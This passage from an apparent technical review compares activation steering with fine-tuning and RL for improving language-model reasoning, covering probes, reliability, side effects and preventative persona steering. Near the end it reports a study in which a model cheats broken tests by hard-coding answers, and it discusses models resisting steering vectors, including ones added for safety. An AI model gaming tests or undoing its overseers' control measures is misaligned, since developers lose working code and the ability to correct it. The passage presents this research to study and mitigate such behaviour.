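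When the program steered before every move, or after every new position as well, more answers changed, but the extra changes mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. Reversing the direction made no consistent difference, and steering randomly chosen heads worked about as well as steering those where success and failure differed most. The vectors did change how long the attempts were and how often the model backtracked, so they were not simply too weak. The researchers may still have missed the best strength, since they compared strengths on only 16 problems per setting.

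### Why a readable signal may not steer

A probe picks up anything that separates success from failure, including things that don't cause success, such as the difficulty of the problem. If a model solves 90 of 100 easy problems and 50 of 100 hard ones, a probe that detected only whether the problem was easy would have an AUROC of about 0.74 without detecting anything about the reasoning. Adding its direction would make the activations look more like those for an easy problem without making the problem any easier. This is a realistic worry because the vectors that Sheng and colleagues found separated easy problems from hard ones along a single direction.

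The signal may not carry over to other problems either. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) warns that a correctness probe can rely on the vocabulary or format of one dataset, and that directions fitted on different tasks can be nearly perpendicular. Even within ChainSearch, the directions for the two labels were about 60 degrees apart at the attention heads, where they were closest.

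A probe may also detect a consequence of good reasoning. Once the model has chosen 10 × 50 in the example, a later layer might encode that 425 is one subtraction away. The probe could then detect success easily, but changing the signal at that point couldn't affect a choice the model had already made.

Even if the signal comes early enough, "more correct" doesn't specify a next step. From 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, good moves include 3 × 10 and 50 ÷ 10. From 3, 10 and 490, the only useful move is to go back. The same vector would have to favour a calculation in the first position and going back in the second. Later layers could turn the vector into the right move only if they already used the signal to choose moves. They may not, even if the model represents the signal. The base and distilled models both represented the backtracking direction, but it affected only the distilled model. Zhang and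 colleagues avoided the problem by choosing among several vectors according to the model's state.

Steering toward "the target is still reachable" could even do harm. If the model uses that signal to decide when to abandon an approach, adding it at a dead end would make the model less likely to backtrack when it should.

Vitenko found a similar gap between reading and steering in Qwen3-1.7B. At each paragraph break, a probe predicted whether the model was about to begin a check that would correct a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.84. These predictions determined when to pause the steering that reduced doubt, so that useful checks could go ahead. This preserved no more accuracy than pausing equally often at random, and it saved only 20 per cent of the tokens instead of 30. Fewer than 2 per cent of the model's checks corrected an answer, so most of the pauses were probably false alarms.

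Vitenko also built the direction using only checks that left a right answer unchanged. The result was almost identical to a direction built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, so steering along it would suppress both kinds of check.

A correctness signal that doesn't work as a steering vector could still help a program decide when to stop or which attempt to keep, or it could be used in training.

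### What a tiny model can settle

ChainSearch is a demanding and in some ways unfair test of fixed steering. In larger models, later layers vary a vector's effect from token to token, but a four-layer model has little room for this.

How the model was trained may matter more than its size. It learned to imitate a search program that often tried bad moves and then abandoned them, so training encouraged it to copy those moves too and did little to make it use a reachability signal when choosing its next move. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the target, which could teach it to use such a signal. Reasoning models trained that way might therefore respond to steering that has no effect here.

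Direct optimisation was also a narrow test. It trained the vector to make a correct final expression more likely at the end of an attempt the model had already written. If that attempt had failed, the vector had to produce a solution that was missing from the working. Sinii and colleagues instead rewarded their vectors for complete solutions that the steered model wrote itself. Training a vector that way in ChainSearch would better test Nwadike and colleagues' argument that optimising for correctness should also find any helpful habits.

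The task also makes a negative result more likely, because whether a move in this game is good depends almost entirely on the exact numbers, and a small model trained on one puzzle may have few bad habits to correct. The positive results from steering larger models' habits do not contradict the failure in ChainSearch, since a vector can improve a habit without containing any information about the right answer.

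### A correctness direction that raised scores

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) challenge that failure more directly in *COMPASS*. They told three instruction-tuned models to answer mathematics problems without explanation, and marked the answers. For each attention head, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of the prompt for wrong answers from the average for right ones. They then steered the eight heads whose directions most strongly favoured the first words that tended to precede right answers.

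One problem has 30 sheep, half giving 1 kg of milk a day and half giving 2 kg. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B answered 15 kg. With steering, it worked out 15 kg for the first half and 30 kg for the second, and answered 45. Accuracy rose in all three models:

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, steered | GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompt | MATH500, direct | MATH500, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 42.4% | 45.2% |
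| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% | 55.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% | 68.4% | 79.8% |

The direction matters. Reversing it lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 46.8 per cent, from 65.0 per cent without steering, in a run with a slightly different baseline. On MATH500, steering the same attention heads with a random vector of the same size didn't help.

But this direction probably reflects whether the model starts by writing out its working more than whether it reasons correctly. Right answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total…", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The researchers chose heads partly for their effect on those first words, and the heads were in the last layer of Llama and the last two of Qwen3-4B. This closely resembles the last-layer vector of Sinii and colleagues, which also favoured "To". In their study, simply starting the answer with "To"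 gave most of the vector's benefit, and the same test would be a useful control here.

The size of the shift also suggests that steering changes a habit. When the researchers compared layers, they moved each chosen head about 16 standard deviations along its direction in Llama and 26 in Qwen3-4B, far outside the range that separates ordinary right and wrong answers.

For Llama, steering also helped most on GSM8K, as did a chain-of-thought prompt. The prompt raised the GSM8K score by 16.6 points and steering raised it by 16.9. The gains were 4.6 and 2.8 points on MATH500, and 5.6 and 1.2 points on HARP, a harder set of competition problems. Steered solutions were usually much shorter than prompted ones, which is a practical advantage, but steering rarely produced more correct answers than the prompt did.

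Dutta and colleagues also steered the heads from which a probe reads correctness best, and accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of model and test. For Qwen3-4B on MATH500, it fell from 55.2 to 30.6 per cent. These models are more than a thousand times larger than those in ChainSearch, but they show the same gap between reading and steering.

A fairer test of their direction would use a model that already writes out its working. If steering raised that model's accuracy without changing the length or format of its solutions, that would be much better evidence that correct reasoning has a direction.

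## Reliability and side effects over long outputs

A steered model can gain eight points on a test by solving twelve new problems in every hundred and failing four that it used to solve. A user with one of those four problems is worse off despite the higher average. Training can cause such losses too. Yue and colleagues' trained model could no longer solve some competition problems that the base model could. To replace training, steering must fail no more often or severely than training does, and both methods have more chances to fail in a long answer.

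### The same vector on different inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. They computed a difference-in-means vector from part of each set and added it to two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, at a range of strengths. They then checked whether more steering raised the score of the intended answer on each question, not just on average. In several sets, more steering lowered that score for almost half of the questions.

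A lower score doesn't always change the answer. If the log-odds of the intended answer fall from 3 to 2.5, its probability falls only from 95 to 92 per cent. But in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which used the same Llama model and 36 sets, steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, and the share varied from 3 to 50 per cent between sets. If the effects followed a bell curve with a third of them below zero, their standard deviation would be more than twice their average.

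Some of this variation had nothing to do with the behaviour being steered. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the answers so that the vector wouldn't favour A or B, but steering still worked better in some datasets when the intended answer was A, and in others when it was B. A bias like this is much harder to find in a page of algebra than in a multiple-choice test.

Steering vectors mostly still worked when the prompt changed. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, and the datasets that had been easy to steer generally stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the model behaved differently under the two prompts. This is a drawback because developers usually steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

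A developer can partly predict which vectors will be unreliable by subtracting one activation from the other in each pair of training examples. The more closely these differences agree in direction, the more inputs the vector works on. Collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem. Different samples of 200 to 500 examples gave almost identical vectors, but these could still push many answers the wrong way. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a straight line.

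These studies tested only computed vectors, on answers one token long. Trained vectors may be more reliable, because training can correct for examples where the vector fails. Conditional methods have improved on fixed ones. When Hsu and colleagues let the steering strength vary, the average score for avoiding repetition rose from 58.5 to 93.75 per cent. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) describes a method that monitors attention heads for signs of a reasoning error and steers only when it detects them. This method beat fixed steering on reasoning tests. Neither result shows how many individual problems got worse. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* points out that researchers usually test a new steering method on datasets made for that method, so it is hard to tell how much the field has improved.

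### When activations leave their normal range

A model's later layers are trained on the activations that ordinary text produces. A strong steering vector can push the activations well outside that range, to values those layers did not encounter in training. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), the vector often has to be at least as long as the activation to have the desired effect.

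Normalisation makes the side effects of steering worse because it weakens, without erasing, the information about the problem already in the hidden state. Suppose the steering vector is as long as the state and at right angles to it. Their sum is √2 times as long as the state, so when the next layer rescales it, the state's original contents shrink to 71 per cent of their usual size. If the vector is twice as long as the state, they shrink to 45 per cent.

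Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separated the intended effect from the damage. They took pairs of opposite answers to the same request, such as a good and a bad restaurant review, and calculated

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)),

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the two answers. If steering changes these from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.09 and 0.01, preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2, but utility falls from −0.4 to −2.2. The model leans further toward the good review and is much less likely to write either one.

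In experiments that varied steering strength, preference rose steadily with strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. Scaling up LoRA and direct weight changes gave similar curves, so this trade-off isn't peculiar to steering. Training has the advantage that the optimiser settles on a suitable size for the change, whereas a developer using a computed vector has to find it by trial and error.

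The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. In one test in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 of Qwen3.5-27B's steered replies were coherent at a strength of 1, but only 63 were coherent at a strength of 3, and 4 at a strength of 5.

Standard tests can miss this kind of collapse. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two chat models towards personas such as "evil" or "humorous" and increased the strength until the text became incoherent. For five of the six personas, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent, even at strengths where the model could no longer write coherently. This is probably because an MMLU answer is a single letter, which is too short to show the problem. A reasoning model has to write thousands of tokens, so a good MMLU score is weak evidence that it can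 be steered safely. Steering only three attention heads, instead of the whole residual stream, produced the personas with much less damage.

Steering fewer tokens also helps keep text fluent, though in one study it made the replies little more useful. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering every token of Llama 3.1 8B's replies raised their perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, from 23.0 to 48.6. Steering only a fifth of the tokens kept it to 27.2. A judge model preferred these replies to the comparison replies 39.6 per cent of the time, compared with 38.4 per cent for steering every token.

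Long answers add another risk, because the model stores the steered states and reuses them whenever it attends to earlier tokens. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) warns that these changes can accumulate and push the state further from its normal range. Vitenko cites work in which editing every token made a model incoherent after a few turns of conversation, but found no such decline when steering only at paragraph breaks. The vector still removed at least 99 per cent of detected doubt at the fiftieth paragraph, and the text became less repetitive as it went on. However, steering did reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

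### Broad skills and several behaviours at once

RLHF has to make a model polite, honest, careful and good at following instructions at once, whereas most steering experiments change one behaviour. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tested two harder cases on Llama 2 7B Chat.

The researchers first tried to weaken the model's coding ability without harming its ability to predict ordinary text. They subtracted a vector for code, added one for text, and measured how often the model's top choice for the next token was right. When accuracy on code fell by 10 per cent, accuracy on text fell by about 3 per cent. When accuracy on code fell by 40 per cent, accuracy on text fell by 20 per cent, so the side effect grew faster than the intended one. Steering against Python alone was no more precise. Damaging a skill is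 also easier than building one, so these results are weak evidence about whether a vector could add a broad skill such as mathematics.

They then steered for five traits at once, including short-sightedness, agreeableness and wealth-seeking. They tried merging the vectors into one by summing or averaging them, with and without weights, but this mostly failed. Only short-sightedness kept a substantial effect in the intended direction.

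Geometry explains some of this. If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of c, their sum pushes the state by 1 + c along each of them. With c = −0.5, each behaviour gets half the push it would get alone. Averaging five perpendicular vectors reduces the push along each one to a fifth.

Adding each vector at a different layer worked better. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had separately, though next-token accuracy fell by a couple of percentage points. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. The fifth trait, political sycophancy, hadn't responded to its own vector even when that vector was used alone.

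Varying the steering strength during an answer can also keep behaviours separate. Hsu and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to fill in two fields of a structured reply with opposite sentiments, using a single direction at each layer. A fixed strength can't do this because it pushes both fields the same way. However, the two sentiments were opposite ends of one scale and never had to appear in the same sentence, as politeness and honesty often must.

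### How small errors add up

Even a slight side effect matters if every step gives it another chance to occur. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If one wrong step ruins the answer, the chance of success is

0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3 per cent.

If steering also spoils 0.5 per cent of the steps that would have been right, accuracy per step falls to 0.98 × 0.995 = 97.5 per cent, and the chance of success falls to 8.0 per cent. That is a loss of two fifths of the successes, from a side effect that would barely show in a test of single steps.

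By the same arithmetic, steering that prevents more errors than it causes raises the chance of success. If the vector halved the model's own errors to 1 per cent of steps and still spoiled 0.5 per cent, the chance of success would rise to 22 per cent.

These calculations assume that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never repairs one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same assumptions but reports that real models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct themselves. Errors may also make further errors more likely, according to findings cited in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). In that case, each error does more harm than the formula predicts. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through the MD5 hashing algorithm in a chain of dependent tool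 calls, with a transcript of 196 steps, and presents the result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. Without repairing errors, a model would need to get 99.65 per cent of steps right to have an even chance of completing all 196.

Self-correction changes the result more than the 0.5 per cent does. If the model repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the chance that a step goes permanently wrong is multiplied by 1 − r:

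| | Errors repaired | Steps permanently wrong | Chance of success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | None | 2.0% | 13.3% |
| Steered | None | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Unsteered | 80% | 0.4% | 67.0% |
| Steered | 80% | 0.5% | 60.7% |
| Steered | 50% | 1.2% | 28.6% |

If steering doesn't affect the model's ability to repair errors, success falls by about 6 points. If it also cuts the share of errors the model repairs from 80 to 50 per cent, success falls by more than half. Vectors that suppress doubt are a particular concern because they work by removing the checks that find errors.

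Scores on complete solutions already reflect any errors from steering that compound across steps. Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors matched full training on competition mathematics by this measure, but whether they would still match it on much longer tasks is an open question.

### Models that recover from steering

Some models can correct themselves while a steering vector is still pushing them off topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them toward an unrelated subject at every token. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

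In one case, a vector for body positions made Llama-3.3-70B explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with a stray reference to optics. This model openly started again in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 trials.

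The researchers also gave Llama the beginnings of its own off-topic answers and let it continue with the vector switched off. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts succeeded. With the vector on, it restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of comparable cases, and half of those restarts succeeded. Steering had therefore caused the mistake and made a successful repair at least four times less common. These rates may not apply to mathematics, because an arithmetic slip is much less obvious than a change of subject. They also exclude corrections that the model made without announcing them.

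This resistance could make a model harder to control for an attacker with access to its activations, and could reduce the harm from a badly chosen vector. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to get back on track if it went off topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. But the model can't distinguish a harmful vector from a helpful one, so it might also undo steering that a developer added for safety. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering toward safety or better reasoning, so their experiment doesn't show how often a model would resist a helpful vector.

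### What training can break

Training changes the weights that the model uses for everything, so learning one task can make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tan and colleagues suggest that steering might avoid this because it leaves the weights unchanged. Turning the vector off restores the original model, but while it is on, the model can be just as impaired as a trained one.

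Hsu and colleagues compared steering with training by adapting models to one task, such as grade-school mathematics or refusing toxic requests, and then testing them on all 11 of their tasks. General instruction-following hardly suffered with any method, but narrower tasks suffered more. LoRA and a related method that trains a small change to the activations sometimes caused severe losses, which steering with a varying strength avoided. When the models were adapted to mathematics, though, LoRA and steering did about equally well. Each method learned from only ten written answers, so we can conclude little about a large training run that mixes many tasks and penalises the model for drifting.

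Reinforcement learning adds the risk of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the developer wanted. A program that checks only the final number gives full credit to a lucky guess, and a reward model trained on people's preferences may give high marks to answers that merely please. Training vectors instead of weights doesn't remove this risk if the reward is the same. Vectors have fewer numbers to adjust, which leaves less room for exploits, but some exploits require few numbers, such as putting more answers in the required box. Vectors computed from the difference between two sets of examples don't involve a reward, but they can still pick up accidental differences between the sets.

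Training can also generalise in unexpected ways. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, also behaves badly on unrelated requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering can cause this too. At a steering strength of 1, only one of 313 replies was both harmful and coherent. At higher strengths, too few replies were coherent for a low count of harmful ones to indicate safety.

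Training can teach a model to imitate a skill without getting better at it. McKenzie and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction. After that, the model restarted more often when they steered it off topic, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They didn't try training the model while the steering vector was active, which might have worked better.

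This evidence doesn't show a clear safety advantage for steering. It also comes from small fine-tuning runs, so it can't show how a steering vector's side effects compare with those of full RLHF or RLVR.

### Reversibility, cost, data and access

A developer can remove a vector completely by setting α to zero before the model starts writing. Detaching a LoRA is just as easy, and reloading the old weights undoes full training but takes more storage and time. Switching a vector off halfway through an answer is less effective because the steered text remains in the context. Even after the researchers removed the vector, Llama openly restarted at most 13.5 per cent of its off-topic answers.

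A vector also takes much less storage than a LoRA or a full set of new weights. Xu and colleagues show that adding a fixed vector after a layer's matrix multiplication is the same as changing the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. A developer could therefore build a fixed vector into the model without slowing it down. Conditional steering needs some extra calculation at every token, and far more if it depends on a second model.

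Finding the right strength can take longer than computing the vector. For Qwen2.5-7B, Hsu and colleagues spent about an hour per task trying fixed strengths, because the model had to write answers at each one and another model often had to mark them. Training a varying strength on ready-made answers took under three minutes. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, trying fixed strengths took nearly three hours and training a varying one took under four minutes. Learning vectors through reinforcement learning takes far more computation. Sinii and colleagues needed nine hours on 16 processors for a much smaller model.

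Computed vectors need the least data, since a few hundred contrasting examples are enough to give a stable direction. Trained vectors may need as much data as full training, since Sinii and colleagues used the same 40,000 problems for both.

Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which many developers don't have. Reading and changing activations is straightforward with an open model but usually impossible through a commercial interface that returns only text. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without showing them its weights or activations, so those customers can train the model but can't steer it.

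## Steering used alongside training

Many of steering's side effects come from changing a model's activations while it answers users. A developer can avoid those side effects by steering only during training and removing the vector before release. Steering used this way can affect what the model learns, but it doesn't replace training, because the released model relies on its weights alone.

### Keeping an unwanted trait out of the weights

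Training a model on medical answers that contain mistakes may make it more likely to invent facts on any subject, much as in emergent misalignment. Researchers can compute a vector for an unwanted trait like this, called a persona vector, and subtract it from the finished model's activations. Preventative steering instead adds the vector throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose one number in the model's state sets how flattering its replies are. The number starts at 1, and the model fits the training examples best when it is 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the number reaches 5. If steering adds 4 during training, the model already fits the examples, so the weights don't change and the number is still 1 when steering is removed. If steering adds only 3, training changes the weights to supply the missing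 1, and the released model ends up at 2. If steering adds 6, training changes the weights to cancel the extra 2, and the released model ends up at −1, less flattering than before training.

*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) tested this on learning new facts. New facts resemble fabrications in that a model wouldn't have stated either before training, so training on new facts may teach it to state things it has low confidence in. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts that postdated its original training data, each presented in 20 different conversations. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6 to 93 per cent, but it also made up more answers to other questions.

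Both kinds of steering could bring made-up answers back to their original level. Steering the finished model reduced its accuracy on the new facts to 37 per cent, while preventative steering left it at 79 per cent. Steering the finished model also lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test, which preventative steering hardly changed. When the training data didn't encourage flattery or made-up answers, preventative steering pushed both below their original levels, as in the example where the program adds 6.

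A sentence in the prompt can have a similar effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" included in the training prompts. When that sentence was removed after training, the model answered in English but still wrote in capitals. The paper suggests that the sentence made the Spanish less surprising, so training changed the weights less.

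*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts, vectors and several other methods in nine experiments where the data taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. Prompts and preventative steering offered the best compromises among the existing methods. Prompts did badly when they couldn't bring out the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to show it, but preventative steering still worked in two of the three such experiments.

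The researchers' own method replaces the vector with a LoRA. They train the LoRA to show the unwanted trait, freeze it during the main training, and then discard it. In one test, every training answer was in French written in a cipher. The model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, though it had never seen an ordinary French word in that training. So the principle can apply to a skill as well as a style. Attaching a random LoRA of the same size did no better than ordinary training, which fits the explanation that the LoRA has to contain the trait. Averaged over all nine experiments, the method seemed to improve on vectors, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

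Preventative steering also has side effects that a knowledge test can miss. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or made-up answers, and measured how often attacks got the models to comply with harmful requests. At the highest steering strength, MMLU scores barely changed, but in the models trained on made-up answers, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 61–91 per cent to 4–22 per cent. This may mostly be a benefit, because the fine-tuning data seems to have weakened refusals and steering counteracted that. The results for sycophancy were mixed. In the largest model, the success rate of those attacks ended where it began, while compliance with another set of unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

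The steering also worked much less well on its target. By the researchers' measure, the models still made things up in at least 70 per cent of test replies. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while the experiment on new facts steered every layer. Each of their results comes from a single training run.

### Steering toward the solution during training

Chen and colleagues apply much the same principle to mathematics, aiming to raise accuracy. In supervised training, a model learns from solutions that someone else wrote. These differ from its own in wording and layout as well as correctness, and training adjusts the weights to reduce all these differences at once. If a vector supplies the wording and layout, more of the adjustment can go toward getting the answer right.

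Before training, the model writes its own answer to every problem. The researchers then run both this answer and the reference solution through the model and compare the activations at a middle layer:

δ = (mean of h over the reference solution) − (mean of h over the model's own answer)

While the model trains on a problem, the program steers its state toward that problem's δ at every token of the solution. The version that usually did best rotates the state slightly in this direction without changing its length, which helps keep the activations in their normal range. At test time there is no vector. These are average accuracies over three training runs, where MBPP is a set of short programming tasks:

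| Model | Training problems | Ordinary training | With vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 58.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 42.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 42.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH, solutions from a reasoning model | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 46.1% | 46.5% |

The direction of the steering vector matters. In single runs on GSM8K, the smallest model scored 59.1 per cent with ordinary training, 54.8 with random vectors and 54.6 with the average vector reversed. There is also some evidence that the vector supplies part of the change that training would otherwise make. Ordinary training moved the model's activations partly along the steering direction, but training with the vector moved them almost at right angles to it. The two kinds of training changed the weights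 by about the same amount overall.

The 15-point gain in distillation repaired only part of the damage from training this small student on a reasoning model's long solutions, which suited it badly. When the same student learned from a teacher that didn't write long chains of thought, it scored 41.6 per cent without any vector. On GSM8K, ordinary reinforcement learning took it to 77.7 per cent, far above the 62.8 per cent that supervised training reached with vectors. So the vectors improved a fairly weak form of training, and a developer might gain more by choosing a better one. The researchers didn't compare their method with distillation in which the teacher scores each token the student writes, which avoids much of the mismatch. None of their students had more than 7 billion parameters.

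They report three ways the method can fail:

- **The direction can be wrong.** For code, the vector toward the reference solution pointed partly away from solutions that pass the tests, with a cosine similarity of about −0.45. A correct program can look very different from the reference. A vector from failing programs toward passing ones raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MBPP by 1.2 points.
- **The layer can be wrong.** The middle layer that suited the Qwen models gave Llama-3.2-3B an average gain of only 0.2 points. On GSM8K, two other layers each beat ordinary training by 1.2 points. Short trial runs can find a better layer, at the cost of about one extra pass through the data.
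- **Steering the trained model again doesn't help.** A model trained with the vector did worse when the program kept adding it at test time, although that matched the conditions of its training.

The last failure makes sense if the vector mainly carries style. Adding the vector at test time to the 1.5-billion-parameter model after ordinary training reduced its GSM8K score from 59.1 to 44.4 per cent, so training did not simply absorb a vector that was already good for steering.

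### Learning from problems with no right answers

When every attempt at a problem is wrong, GRPO has nothing to learn from, so Chen and colleagues use a vector to rank the wrong attempts. Before training, they compute a correctness direction as the difference in means between the model's right and wrong attempts. During training, the program measures how far the second half of each wrong attempt lies along this direction, and adjusts its credit:

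credit = GRPO credit + 0.1 × s

Here s is the attempt's score along the direction, measured in standard deviations from the average for that problem. If all the attempts are wrong, the GRPO credit is 0, so an attempt with s = 1 gets +0.1 and one with s = −1 gets −0.1. These credits are small compared with the −0.6 that a wrong attempt received in the earlier example with one right answer in four, but they give the model something to learn from.

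The program here only reads the model's activations and doesn't change them. This avoids the problem that directions which detect correctness often fail to improve reasoning when researchers steer with them. A ranking only has to be right more often than not about which failed attempt was closer to correct, and doesn't have to guide the model's next step.

The benefit is small, though. Over three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, the ranking raised the average score from 77.6 to 78.1 per cent, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. Another method, which assigns credit according to the model's uncertainty at each token, reached 78.6, and the two together reached 78.9. Llama-3.2-3B gained more, from 81.8 to 84.5 per cent on GSM8K and from 26.6 to 32.0 on MATH500, but these results come from single runs. Like any reward based on activations, this one could teach a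 model to produce activations that resemble those of a right answer without getting more answers right. Keeping the adjustment small and applying it only to wrong attempts limits this risk.

### Steering to write training data

Steering can also produce the examples for ordinary fine-tuning. In *S3-CoT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used steering this way to teach models to reason more briefly. They computed a length vector from prompts that asked for long and short solutions, then used it to steer each model toward short solutions to GSM8K problems. They fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions, starting with slightly shortened ones and moving on to much shorter ones. These examples matched the model's usual style because the model had written them itself.

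This arrangement makes steering's unreliability much less of a problem. If strong steering turns a solution into repetitive nonsense, the program discards it instead of showing it to a user. Filtering was possible without an answer key, by keeping only the problems for which the model gave the same answer at every steering strength. For Qwen2.5-7B, this kept 4,564 of 6,838 problems, and 99.9 per cent of their answers were right. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it kept only 517, so the filter is much less useful for a weaker model.

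Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on steered solutions that had been checked against the answer key shortened its answers on four mathematics tests by 22 per cent and raised its average accuracy from 54.3 to 55.4 per cent. A prompt asking for efficient reasoning shortened answers by 36 per cent but lowered accuracy to 52.9 per cent. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the fine-tuning shortened answers by 16 per cent, and accuracy slipped from 81.9 to 81.3 per cent. The best of the reinforcement learning methods compared shortened them by 56 per cent, with accuracy of 80.9 per cent. Steering therefore produced useful training data with little compute, but training directly for short answers shortened the reasoning model's answers much more.

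### Writing a vector into the weights

A developer may want a steering vector's effect without having to add the vector at every token. *Representation Tuning* (2024) describes one way to do this, using an honesty vector for Llama-2-13b-chat. The method trains some of the attention weights so that activations at a chosen layer line up with the vector, rather than training the model to produce particular words. The project compared the result with adding the vector during generation and with ordinary fine-tuning on honest or dishonest answers.

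Ordinary fine-tuning was much better at making the model call true statements false and false ones true. The models tuned toward dishonesty with the vector tended to call everything false or to answer almost at random, which suggests that the vector partly represented the word "false". On questions about common misconceptions, tuning with the honesty vector did better than ordinary fine-tuning and about as well as the best live steering. It also had the strongest effect of the three methods on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a wallet full of cash. The honesty-tuned model was also harder to steer toward dishonesty afterwards. The project didn't test reasoning, and all its questions had two possible answers.

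It is also possible to edit the weights directly, with no training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this to make five models answer more briefly. For a direction d of length 1, they changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

W' = W + a(ddᵀW)

This edit multiplies a matrix's output along d by 1 + a. With a = 0.5, a contribution of 2 becomes 3, but a contribution of 0 stays at 0. Unlike adding a vector, this edit can only amplify signals the layer already produces.

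The researchers then trained the edited models further, as a customer might. The edit had cut the average answer to a request for a very brief summary from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. After RLHF the average was 59.4, and all five models kept nearly all of the effect or became even briefer. After supervised fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, the three Llama models stayed brief, but Qwen3-14B regained most of its original length and SOLAR-10.7B regained all of it. A similar edit to the models' refusals also mostly survived RLHF, but supervised fine-tuning undid much of it. The two kinds of training used different data, so these results don't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better.

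Further training reversed less than 1 per cent of the edit, even in models that had gone back to their old behaviour. The training had apparently restored that behaviour in some other way, so inspecting the weights can't confirm that steering still works, and a developer has to test the model's answers again.

### What developers use steering for

None of this work shows whether any developer steers the reasoning of a deployed model. The closest to a product trial is Google's test with Gemini, which concerned truthfulness, and a team ended up preferring a written system prompt. The experiment on learning new facts came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so the company supports research on steering, but this doesn't show that its products use it.

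Some production systems read activations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which probes detect misuse such as cybercrime. These probes raise an alarm without changing what the model writes, so a mistake can cause a false alarm but can't disrupt a chain of reasoning.

The researchers' own experiments use steering to correct a fault that training can leave behind. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing in special answers for the faulty tests. They computed a direction that separates cheating from declining to cheat, and put an upper limit on it:

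h' = h − max(0, p − τ)v

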